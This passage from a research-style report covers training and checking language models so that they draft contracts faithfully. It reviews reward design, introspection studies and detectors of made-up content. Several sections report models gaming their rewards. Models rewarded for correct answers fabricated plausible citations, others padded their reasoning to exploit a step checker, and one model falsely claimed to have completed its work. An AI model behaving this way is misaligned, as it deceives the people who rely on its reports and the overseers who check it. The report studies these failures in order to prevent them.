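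The team prompted a model in three ways to create the preferred answers. The strictest prompt only lets it select and order sentences from the source. A looser one also allows short linking phrases. In the third, one model writes an answer and another criticises it, and they repeat this until the answer copies enough from the source.

Each question gets three copying responses and three ordinary ones. Software filters out those that are unfaithful, irrelevant or hard to read, and a judge model ranks the rest. Where the right answer is known, the team adds it to the end of the best copying response and adds wrong answers to the others. The model then has to learn that a response full of quotations can still reach the wrong conclusion. The whole process produces about five pairs per question, or roughly 1,800 from only 365 questions.

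The resulting model, CopyPasteLLM, outperformed rival methods on FaithEval, a test in which passages contradict common knowledge and the correct answers follow the passage. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6%, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. With two other base models, the lead was about 12 percentage points.

This result is less impressive than the small number of training questions makes it look, because 241 of the 365 came from FaithEval. The team tested on different questions, but the strongest rival, Context-DPO, had been trained on another benchmark, ConFiQA. On ConFiQA, Context-DPO beat CopyPasteLLM by 5 to 8 points with one base model and roughly tied with it with another. CopyPasteLLM's training still carried over to some extent, raising average accuracy on ordinary passages, mostly from ConFiQA, from 90.3% to 95.7%.

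Long and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity before and after training. Their analysis suggests that training reduced the models' reliance on what they remembered more than it changed how they processed the source. That would help with a contract with unusual terms, since a model should copy a surprising salary from the note, not replace it with a typical one.

It wouldn't necessarily help with a missing salary. The FaithEval and ConFiQA passages always contain the expected answer, so a model that copies something into every field could score well. Changing "thirty days" to "sixty days" also barely lowers copy coverage, a weakness it shares with the word-by-word score for locked text.

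Preference training can make a model worse at abstaining. When Shan and colleagues applied this method to their four models after the worked examples, three abstained correctly less often. TLive-Omni-4B's rate of correct abstention fell from 92.2% to 74.1%. The result depends heavily on which answers the preference pairs compare, and pairs about copying don't teach a model when to abstain.

### What happens when only the final answer counts?

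In reinforcement learning, a model tries out its own answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A common version is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a program or another model scores them. As Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, set it out, each answer then gets an "advantage":

> **advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)**

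Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on each update and a penalty for moving far from the original model keep the model from changing too fast.

Suppose a model writes four drafts of Duarte's agreement. Two leave the start date open and two contain "1 March 2027", which happens to match the signed agreement. The choice of reward reverses what the model learns:

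| | Reward for matching the signed agreement | Advantage | Reward for following the note | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date left open | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| "1 March 2027" | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If all four drafts contained an invented date, they would all get the same reward and an advantage of 0. The model would learn nothing from them, because GRPO can only compare answers the model already produces. This is a good reason to start with worked examples, especially for models like those in Usman's tests that never used an escape value.

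Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured what a reward for right answers does in practice. Their model answers medical exam questions by searching for evidence, writing a summary with citations and then giving an answer. They compared three versions:

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
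| Then rewards for correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 4.7% |

A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the cited passages supports it. Rewarding only the final answer improved accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled fabrication. The model had learned to answer from memory and add citations that looked right.

The third version uses a gate, so that a correct answer earns nothing unless the evidence summary passes:

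> **reward = gate × correct + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches**

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, "relevance" is the share of searches that found something useful, and "searches" rises from 0 to 1 as the model uses up its search allowance. A separate checker scores each claim against the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, "support" is the average score and the gate is 1. Otherwise, "support" is −0.5 and the gate is 0. Without the two search terms, a correct answer whose claims all score 0.9 gets a reward of 1.45, and the same answer with one unsupported claim gets −0.25.

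When Chen and colleagues removed the gate but kept the separate reward for support, fabrication rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. With both removed, it was 28.5%. When they replaced the evidence with passages about other questions, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the gated model but only 5.2 for the version rewarded for answers alone, which suggests that the gated model was using the evidence it found.

For a contract, the equivalent would be to give no credit for correct slots in a draft that also contains an invented term.

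### Checking the reasoning as well

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its final text more or less faithful to the source, depending on the model. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions about a passage. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the share of faithful answers fell from 90.1% to 81.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and fell slightly for an even smaller Qwen model. The share rose from 66.2% to 77.3% for a small DeepSeek model, but the reasoning that model wrote before its answers became less faithful.

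Bad reasoning can matter even when the answer is right. If a model's reasoning includes the false rule that press operators always start on the first of the month, the model may correctly leave Duarte's date blank but then apply the rule in the next agreement. Nie and colleagues tested something similar by writing new questions based on unsupported steps in the reasoning of two models. The models gave unfaithful answers 59% and 49% of the time, although the researchers had chosen the hardest of five questions for each case.

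The FaithRL training method rewards individual reasoning steps. When the final answer is correct, each sentence of reasoning gets 1 point if a checker finds that the passage supports it and loses 1 point if the checker does not. When the answer is wrong, every sentence loses a point. The software also cuts off the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and has the model try again from there. Comparing the two continuations shows the model which step caused the problem.

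FaithRL raised the share of faithful answers to 79.8% for the DeepSeek model and 91.5% for Qwen3-1.7B. The second attempts contributed most. Without them, the DeepSeek model reached 67.2%, barely above where it started.

A contract drafter may not need such detailed rewards, because a program can check most of the finished document. These rewards could be useful for conditional clauses, where the model has to work out a yes or no from the facts and could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

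### Cases that differ only in the evidence

Shan and colleagues address guessing more directly by training on two versions of the same question with different evidence. If they remove redundant evidence, the answer should stay the same. If they remove the only evidence or add an unresolved contradiction, the model should abstain. If they replace the key evidence, the answer may have to change.

The model writes two responses to each version. The software scores every combination of a response i to the first version and a response j to the second:

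> **score = (reward for i + reward for j) ÷ 2 + 0.25 × C**

C is a weighted count of the fields that are right in both responses, such as the chosen answer and the decision to abstain. When only one version has the evidence, a model that always answers or always abstains can't get the bonus for deciding correctly whether to abstain in both. The reward for each individual response is also lower for answering without evidence than for abstaining needlessly.

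The table compares the models after the worked examples alone and after this further training.

| Model | Abstained when they should | Abstained needlessly | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 53.0% → 59.1% | 22.5% → 15.6% | 20.1% → 18.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.2% → 89.1% | 13.4% → 11.2% | 14.1% → 12.4% |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 92.2% → 98.8% | 29.1% → 27.3% | 12.6% → 11.8% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 86.4% → 94.6% | 26.0% → 26.0% | 13.7% → 11.2% |

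A violation is a response that answers when it should abstain, gives a wrong value or cites a source that wasn't there. Before any training, violation rates were 21.5% to 32.3%, so most of the reduction came from the worked examples. The paired training added a smaller gain without making the models abstain more on questions they could answer. When the team removed the bonus for fields that were right in both versions, violation rates returned to roughly their level after the worked examples.

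Needless abstention is still a practical problem. Even the best of these models abstained on 11.2% of answerable questions. If a contract model omitted each of the four values in Duarte's note at that rate, independently of the others, about 38% of such agreements would have at least one unnecessary gap. At TLive-Omni-4B's rate, it would be 72%. Users who often see unnecessary gaps may stop paying attention to the necessary ones.

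The method also penalises responses in the wrong format. This is safe here because the format includes a field for abstaining. In a form with no way to abstain, the same penalty would push a model towards inventing an entry, which is how Usman explains the behaviour of GPT-5.5.

### Can one model be both faithful and inventive?

A contract model sometimes has to write freely, as when someone asks for a clause about Duarte's working hours. Training a model never to add anything could make it bad at this. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in several ways and tested it on faithful summaries and creative writing:

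| Training | Summaries with invented content | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Reward for faithfulness only | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reward for writing only | 24.3% | 43.4% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 28.8% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 27.5% |

Each reward alone improved one ability and damaged the other. HARPO combines them with a gate much like the one in *MedAgent-R1*. An answer earns 1 point plus a reward for good writing if a checker finds nothing invented in it. If the checker finds invented content, the answer gets no writing reward and loses points equal to the invented share of the text.

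The order of training tasks also matters. HARPO begins with 95% creative-writing tasks and gradually reduces their share to 5%. When the researchers reversed the order, the creative-writing score rose to 34.3%, but 9.6% of summaries contained invented content, more than before training. The tasks a model is trained on last seem to strongly influence its behaviour.

HARPO therefore shows that one small model can get better at both kinds of task. But the tasks came in separate prompts, so the model never had to switch between them within a document. In Duarte's agreement, it would have to keep five clauses fixed and write a sixth, where it could choose the wording but shouldn't invent a notice period.

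The size of HARPO's penalty is also unsuitable for contracts. A 13-word non-compete clause makes up 10% of a 130-word agreement and 1% of a 1,300-word one. If every draft in a group contains that clause, the longest draft loses the fewest points, even though the clause harms Duarte equally in all of them.

### Exploiting the checker

All these rewards depend on a checker, and a model can learn to exploit its weaknesses during training. Nie and colleagues found that models began to produce reasoning steps that were true but added nothing, because each supported sentence earned a point. They penalized sentences that kept repeating an earlier one. With the same incentive, a model writing a cover letter for a contract could fill it with harmless restatements of the template.

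Chen and colleagues checked for two other tricks, writing vague claims that almost any passage would support and searching for text that repeats the intended answer. They found little sign of either. The gated model mentioned about as many specific medical terms per sentence as the version rewarded only for answers, and its searches were hardly closer to its answers than in the model trained on examples alone.

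They also measured fabrication with a model other than the one that supplied the rewards, and had two doctors review 300 claims. The doctors rejected 29.9% of claims from the version rewarded for answers and 5.2% from the gated version. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the automatic judge had rejected, so these rates aren't typical, but the large gap supports the main result.

The HARPO figures are less reliable because the same checker provided the training rewards and judged the final summaries. In a test with human labels, that checker missed about 39% of the summaries that contained inventions. Training could have taught the model to produce more of the inventions that the checker misses. Even if it didn't, the 1.1% is probably too low. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't report having people or another model check those summaries.

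Exact comparison of locked text and slot values is harder for a model to exploit, because persuasive wording does not raise the score. For newly written passages, developers should use a different claim checker for the final test than the one used in training.

### A proposed training set for contracts

These studies train or test models on web tasks, product questions, medical exams, short passages and general writing, but not on contracts. Some of the training did carry over to new question sets, but a contract differs from all of these tasks because it mixes locked text, slots and requested clauses. The following proposal is therefore untested.

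The basic unit would be a pair of cases with the same template and nearly the same note. The two notes would differ in one respect, and only the affected part of the draft should change. For Duarte's agreement, the pairs could include these:

| First note | Second note | How the second draft should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a start date of 1 March 2027 | Gives no start date | A visible gap replaces the date |
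| Gives a start date of 1 March 2027 | Gives only Karl's last day, 28 February 2027 | A visible gap replaces the date, perhaps with a question about 1 March |
| Gives a salary of $4,200 | Gives $4,200 in one place and $4,500 in another | A question replaces the salary |
| Grants the training days | Doesn't mention training days | A question replaces clause 5 |
| Requests no new terms | Requests a clause on a four-day week | One new clause appears, with a label |
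| Requests a six-month non-compete clause | Requests a non-compete clause with no length | A gap replaces the six months |
| Mentions five training days | Mentions ten training days | Clause 5 stays the same, with a warning about the conflict |

The first four pairs teach the model when to abstain. The next two teach it which details a request for new language leaves open. The last covers the error Lauritsen and Westermann saw, in which a model changed fixed wording to match a user's answer.

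A program could build each note from a list of facts, and that list would serve as the answer key. A language model could then rewrite the notes as untidy emails, and people would need to check that it hadn't dropped or added any facts. A lawyer should settle the doubtful cases, such as whether "the Monday after Karl leaves" is precise enough to count as a start date.

Training could begin with worked examples and then move to GRPO with three rules taken from these studies:

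1. A draft earns nothing for its correct entries or the quality of a new clause if it contains an unsupported value, an altered locked word or a term nobody requested.
2. A needless gap costs points, but fewer than an invention.
3. The model earns a bonus when it handles both notes in a pair correctly.

If half the training notes lacked a start date, the model might learn to expect missing dates and overlook dates that are present. One solution is to add many ordinary notes with nothing missing, so that gaps are about as common as in the company's own files. Some training cases should also use forms with no escape value, where the right response is to report that the form can't be completed honestly.

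The final test should use templates that the model hasn't seen. A developer could train on employment and sale agreements, then test on leases with real notes and a separate checker. The developer should report separate rates for inventions, needless gaps and changes to locked text. The same pairs might also help train a model to report which parts it invented, though a model that drafts more faithfully won't necessarily describe its own drafts more accurately.

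The comparison also needs an untrained model, used with software that keeps locked text away from the model and accepts only positions in the note as its output. To be worthwhile, training would have to reduce the errors that remain with this design, such as choosing Karl's date or adding a notice period to a clause about working hours.

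## Can a model report which parts it invented?

A model that still has the source can find some of its own inventions, but so can any other model with the same documents. It is harder to tell whether the model that wrote a draft has extra information about it. If it does, Calder Printing should ask that model which parts of an agreement it made up; otherwise, the company may as well use whichever checker is best.

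### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is a model's own statement about which parts of its output lack support in the source. The term covers three different activities:

- **Labelling while writing.** The model attaches a citation or a provenance label to each passage as it goes. A provenance label marks the passage as copied, derived from the source or newly written.
- **Checking afterwards.** Someone gives the model the finished draft and the source, and asks which parts have no support.
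- **Introspection.** The model reports how it produced a passage, using traces of that process in its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes).

Suppose a model has written "1 March 2027" in Ines Duarte's agreement, and the user asks where the date came from. If the model rereads the note and finds no date, it is checking the note. Its answer would count as introspection only if it depended on what happened inside the model when it wrote the date.

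A reader can't tell from the answer which of these happened, because a model could plausibly write "I assumed a typical start date" about any unsupported date. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model's account of how it wrote a creative text isn't valid introspection. They accept one minimal example of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are.

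Written reasoning can also look like introspection, as when Barali and Paudel's model noted that its list was short before padding it. But people or software could search such reasoning for warning signs without relying on the model to introspect.

### Would another model do just as well?

A direct test would start with drafts in which a model had invented something without prompting. A researcher would give each draft, with its template and note, to three checkers:

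1. the model that wrote it, in the same session;
2. the same model in a new session;
3. a different model of similar ability.

If the writer found more of the inventions than the others at the same rate of false flags, its self-report would add information beyond theirs. The researcher would have to hide any reasoning the writer wrote down from all three or show it to all three. Otherwise, the writer could do better just because it had access to that reasoning.

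The closest experiments use quiz questions instead of completed documents. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen knew more of the answers. When the researchers hid the answers to reduce that advantage, they still found little sign that a model was better at judging itself.

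In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a small exception for factual questions. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read another model's activations usually did about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions, so a probe reading the other model could succeed by predicting that model's result. On the questions where the models differed, probes that read the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

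Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage comes from how each model retrieves facts from memory. That could help a little with values that a drafting model remembers instead of reading in the note. However, the probes predicted whether an answer was true, and a start date can be true even if the model invented it.

Other papers report more evidence that models can introspect. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour had information about themselves that other models couldn't learn from the same data. They struggled to predict behaviour that involved a long output, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that leading models have privileged access to how they tend to respond. But a model could correctly predict that it usually fills in missing dates and still be unable to identify the agreements in which it did so.

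Models can also be poor at ordinary checking. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 200 difficult science questions and 200 competition maths problems. Only about a quarter of its rejections were valid, meaning that the answer was wrong and the model identified the exact error. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and had no source to consult, so the result is weak evidence of how well models can check a 24-word note for a date.

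### Is a model less confident when it invents?

A reviewer who asks the model how confident it is in each entry, then checks the least confident ones first, could end up checking the wrong entries. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models 200 questions, half with known answers and half about things such as fictional people, invented citations and future events. The models reported the highest confidence when they were making things up.

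The study measures this with the AUC (area under the curve), which compares every correct answer with every fabricated one:

> **AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence) ÷ (all pairs)**

A value of 1 means every correct answer has a higher confidence than every fabrication, and random confidence scores would give 0.5. Mason and Anand's models scored between 0.28 and 0.36.

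Suppose a model gives these scores for Duarte's agreement:

| Entry | In the note? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Duarte | Yes | 97% |
| 1 March 2027 | No | 96% |
| Calder Printing | Yes | 95% |
| press operator | Yes | 93% |
| $4,200 | Yes | 90% |

Each of the four supported entries forms a pair with the invented date. Only Duarte's name has a higher confidence than the date, so the AUC is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25.

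An AUC below 0.5 is still informative, because a reviewer can reverse the order and check the most confident entries first. This turns an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72 and one of 0.36 into 0.64. In the example, the reviewer would reach the invented date second.

This doesn't mean that a confident entry is probably false. Duarte's name has the highest confidence and is correct. The AUC doesn't give a cut-off for deciding which entries to check, and the reversal might not hold for another model or kind of document. Before using the scores, Calder Printing would have to measure whether false entries in its own drafts get higher or lower confidence than correct ones.

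The reversal may not be universal. Mason and Anand tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which answered from memory, and their paper describes the confidence test only briefly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when questions were suitably formatted.

Mason and Anand got better results from token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its AUC was 0.757. Without checking, 75.8% of the models' responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% ranked most suspicious by entropy raised this to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when responses were chosen by length. Entropy failed on citations, where the models generated fake references with lower entropy than real ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether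 fabrications generally have higher or lower entropy, which makes the signal hard to apply elsewhere.

Under constrained decoding, a developer would have to record the entropy before the software removes any tokens, because a forced choice can have an entropy of zero.

Mason and Anand also prove, under their assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only the text and lacks the resources to verify it can't tell a plausible fabrication from the truth. This result doesn't apply to Duarte's agreement, because the reviewer has the note and can read it in seconds.

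### Can a model recognise its own words?

Developers can write the beginning of a model's answer and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Several experiments test whether the model can later identify the words it didn't choose.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the word was intentional, the models typically called it an accident.

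Lindsey then used concept injection, which here meant recording the model's activations when it was about to discuss bread, subtracting its average activations for other words, and adding the resulting pattern to its activations at another time. When Lindsey added this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have the same effect. The model's judgment therefore depended on its activations before the answer as well as on how odd the word looked.

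In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", although newer models may be better at it.

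Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied a similar judgment in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then say whether someone had prefilled its answer. They began the answer themselves with "Haggis is". For haggis and four other topics, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%.

The researchers then replaced the data the model had stored while reading the question with data stored while reading a request to describe haggis. The answer stayed the same, but the probability that the model called it "prefilled" fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. In all eight topics tested, the opposite swap could make the model deny having chosen answers it had chosen freely. The model seems to compare the answer with what it had been going to write.

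This comparison doesn't show whether the source supports a phrase, as these examples from Duarte's agreement illustrate:

| | The source supports it | The source doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose the words | "Ines Duarte", copied from the note | "1 March 2027", made up |
| Something else supplied the words | The notice period, inserted by a program | A non-compete clause, pasted in from another contract |

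A model that recognised its own words perfectly would identify the invented date as its own, because it chose that date, but not the notice period, which is exactly as the template requires. It would still have to check the note to find out that the date was invented.

### Do models mention a problem without being asked?

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models comment, without being asked, when their output is altered. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word or phrase. Pairing 100 questions with 101 replacements gave 10,100 trials per model.

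Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of the answers mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% stated that it had been substituted. Others attributed the word to a typo, the user's question or the model's own mistake. After software inserted "rowboat", for example, one model apologised for its mistake and explained what it had meant to say.

The substitutions did affect the models' predictions. Cetoli measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gives the next token a lower probability, and found that it rose after the substitutions in all 19 models. But the model with the largest rise commented in only 13% of answers, and the one that commented most often had a much smaller rise.

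These models had at most about 72 billion parameters and weren't asked to look for mistakes, so asking a stronger model directly might work much better. Higher surprisal also isn't evidence of introspection, since an unrelated word would disturb the predictions of any model that read the text. The benchmark does show that a model's failure to mention a mistake is poor evidence that its answer has none. An invented start date would probably be even harder to notice than an unrelated word, because it fits the sentence.

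### How much do these tests show about introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a good test of introspection must require the model to use information that isn't available from its input. The test must also require the model to represent something about its own state, such as "I guessed this", and not merely react to that state.

A later test of Lindsey's injection experiment added a "gaslight" condition, in which the researchers left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B showed the same pattern as Claude in the original test, but they also reported injected thoughts in many gaslight trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation. Both may simply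 have been detecting that something was unusual.

This is a strong objection to treating injection reports as introspection. It applies less directly to the "bread" experiment, where the effect depended on whether the injected word matched the forced one. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models, and they don't conclude that models lack introspection. They think developers could probably train models to tell the two manipulations apart.

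Another of their results bears more directly on where a value came from. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, that conflicted with facts the models remembered. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations favoured the remembered or the supplied answer. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% for the supplied one. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier given only the names, such as France and Rome, and it scored 50% and 55%.

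The model's predictions therefore didn't require access to its activations. Similarly, a drafting model might label a salary "from the note" because salaries usually come from notes, whether or not this one did.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models raise false alarms. The researchers altered a model's activations at one of ten positions in a text, or left them unchanged, and asked the model which position had changed. A random guess among the positions would be right 10% of the time.

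| Model | Named the altered position | Named a position when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Small changes to the answer format had a large effect. Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of unaltered texts when the position labels were A to J in order, but on only 13% when they were digits in a shuffled order. The researchers had chosen concepts and settings that worked well, so these figures favour the models.

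Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two groups of attention heads, which move information between tokens. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other helped select the position. When the researchers suppressed the first group, the model often answered "none" even though the second group still had the location, so a model can fail to report information it contains.

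Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found the same gap in November. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a simple probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. But when the alteration was made at a later layer, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time.

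A probe could identify the sentence 37.2% of the time even before the model was trained, so the network's structure alone carries some of the information. Rubin and colleagues conclude that correct reports in this test don't imply a general ability to inspect internal computation. Detecting a large artificial change is also a different task from recalling whether an ordinary-looking date came from a note.

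### Detecting inventions from activations

If the activations contain information that a model doesn't report, software could read them directly. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes. A probe gives each token a score:

> **score = σ(w · h + b)**

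h is the list of activations for the token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens.

Claude 4 Sonnet created the training labels by searching the web for each name, date or citation in a model's answers. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers. AUC is the chance that a made-up item scores higher than a real one.

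| Method | AUC | Made-up items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Disagreement in meaning among repeated answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small adjustments to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes clearly beat the older methods, but Obeso and colleagues consider them too unreliable for practical use. In a test where the system stopped answering when a score was too high, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

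The probes also worked nearly as well on text from other models, with AUCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. They therefore seem to detect mostly general signs of falsehood that another model can pick up by reading the text. This means an open model could monitor a closed model's output. It is also further evidence against a large advantage for self-report.

These probes are trained for the wrong task for contracts, because their labels were based on checking text against the web instead of a supplied source. The labelling process treated any item it couldn't verify as made up. Duarte's salary probably isn't online, so a correct $4,200 would be labelled a fabrication. A real case that nobody supplied would pass. Obeso and colleagues mention earlier probes by CH-Wang and colleagues that look for conflicts with a supplied document, which is closer to what a contract needs.

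### Labels and citations written by the model

Reviewers can use a model's citations to see where to look, but Abbas and colleagues found that models also attach citations to answers from memory. Provenance labels have a similar weakness, since the models in Wei and colleagues' study had the most trouble labelling inferences, where a reviewer most needs help.

Training can improve citations if the reward depends on an outside check, as it did for the medical model MedAgent-R1. A similar method might teach a contract model to label new wording, with people or a program supplying the correct labels.

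A claim without a citation isn't always invented. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, separates claims with their own citation from uncited claims whose support appears elsewhere. It puts structural and other uncheckable statements in further groups. It counts a claim as supported only after checking the evidence. A contract tool that flagged every uncited phrase would produce many pointless warnings.

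*R2VC* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that uses a model's own verdict but gives it little weight. A separate model judges how well the cited passages support the claim, and that judgement has a weight of 0.6 in the score. Agreement between the two models' verdicts has a weight of 0.1. The weights are a design choice and don't measure how reliable self-reports are.

External checks matter most for small models. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters correct themselves only when they have a strong external checker.

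Asking a model to review its work first may not help either. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a model reviewed its plan and correctly identified everything it had to do, but then accepted its own unsupported claim to have finished. The paper argues that a checker needs fixed standards of evidence, access to outside proof, a permanent record of failed attempts and the power to stop the work from being marked complete. A second model doesn't provide any of these by itself.

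### A useful report on Duarte's agreement

Suppose the draft contains the made-up start date, and the user has also requested a clause on a four-day week. A useful report would list the passages that came from outside the template, with the evidence for each:

| Passage | Label | Evidence or question |
|---|---|---|
| Ines Duarte, Calder Printing, press operator, $4,200 | Copied | The matching words in the note |
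| Clause 5, on training days | Included by a rule | "She does get the training days" |
| 1 March 2027 | No support | When does she start? |
| Ten hours a day, Monday to Thursday | Requested | The user's message about working hours |
| The employer may change these days with one week's notice | Not requested | Delete this? It conflicts with clause 4. |

The report should also list any required clause that is missing. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes software that displays evidence in a helpful way. It shows how closely each extracted entry matches the source and finds three paragraphs that may support it.

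One omission from a model's report of what it invented can matter more than everything the report gets right. If the report identifies the made-up date but not the sentence about one week's notice, a reviewer may correct the date and approve the agreement. Duarte's working days could then change at short notice, under a term nobody asked for. The report would have done harm if the reviewer would otherwise have read the new clause carefully.

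False flags are a problem too. Suppose Calder Printing prepares 200 agreements with five values each, and 20 of the 1,000 values are made-up start dates. A detector with the best probe's rates in the table would catch about 14 of the 20. It would also flag 98 of the 980 supported values, so seven out of eight flags would be false. A reviewer who saw mostly correct names and salaries on the list might stop reading it carefully.

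A program that searched the note for each date would catch all 20, because none of them appears there. Self-report is therefore more useful for new prose, where a simple comparison doesn't work. Even there, an outside checker should examine the passages that the model labelled "copied" or "requested", because some of them may be inventions that the model mislabelled.
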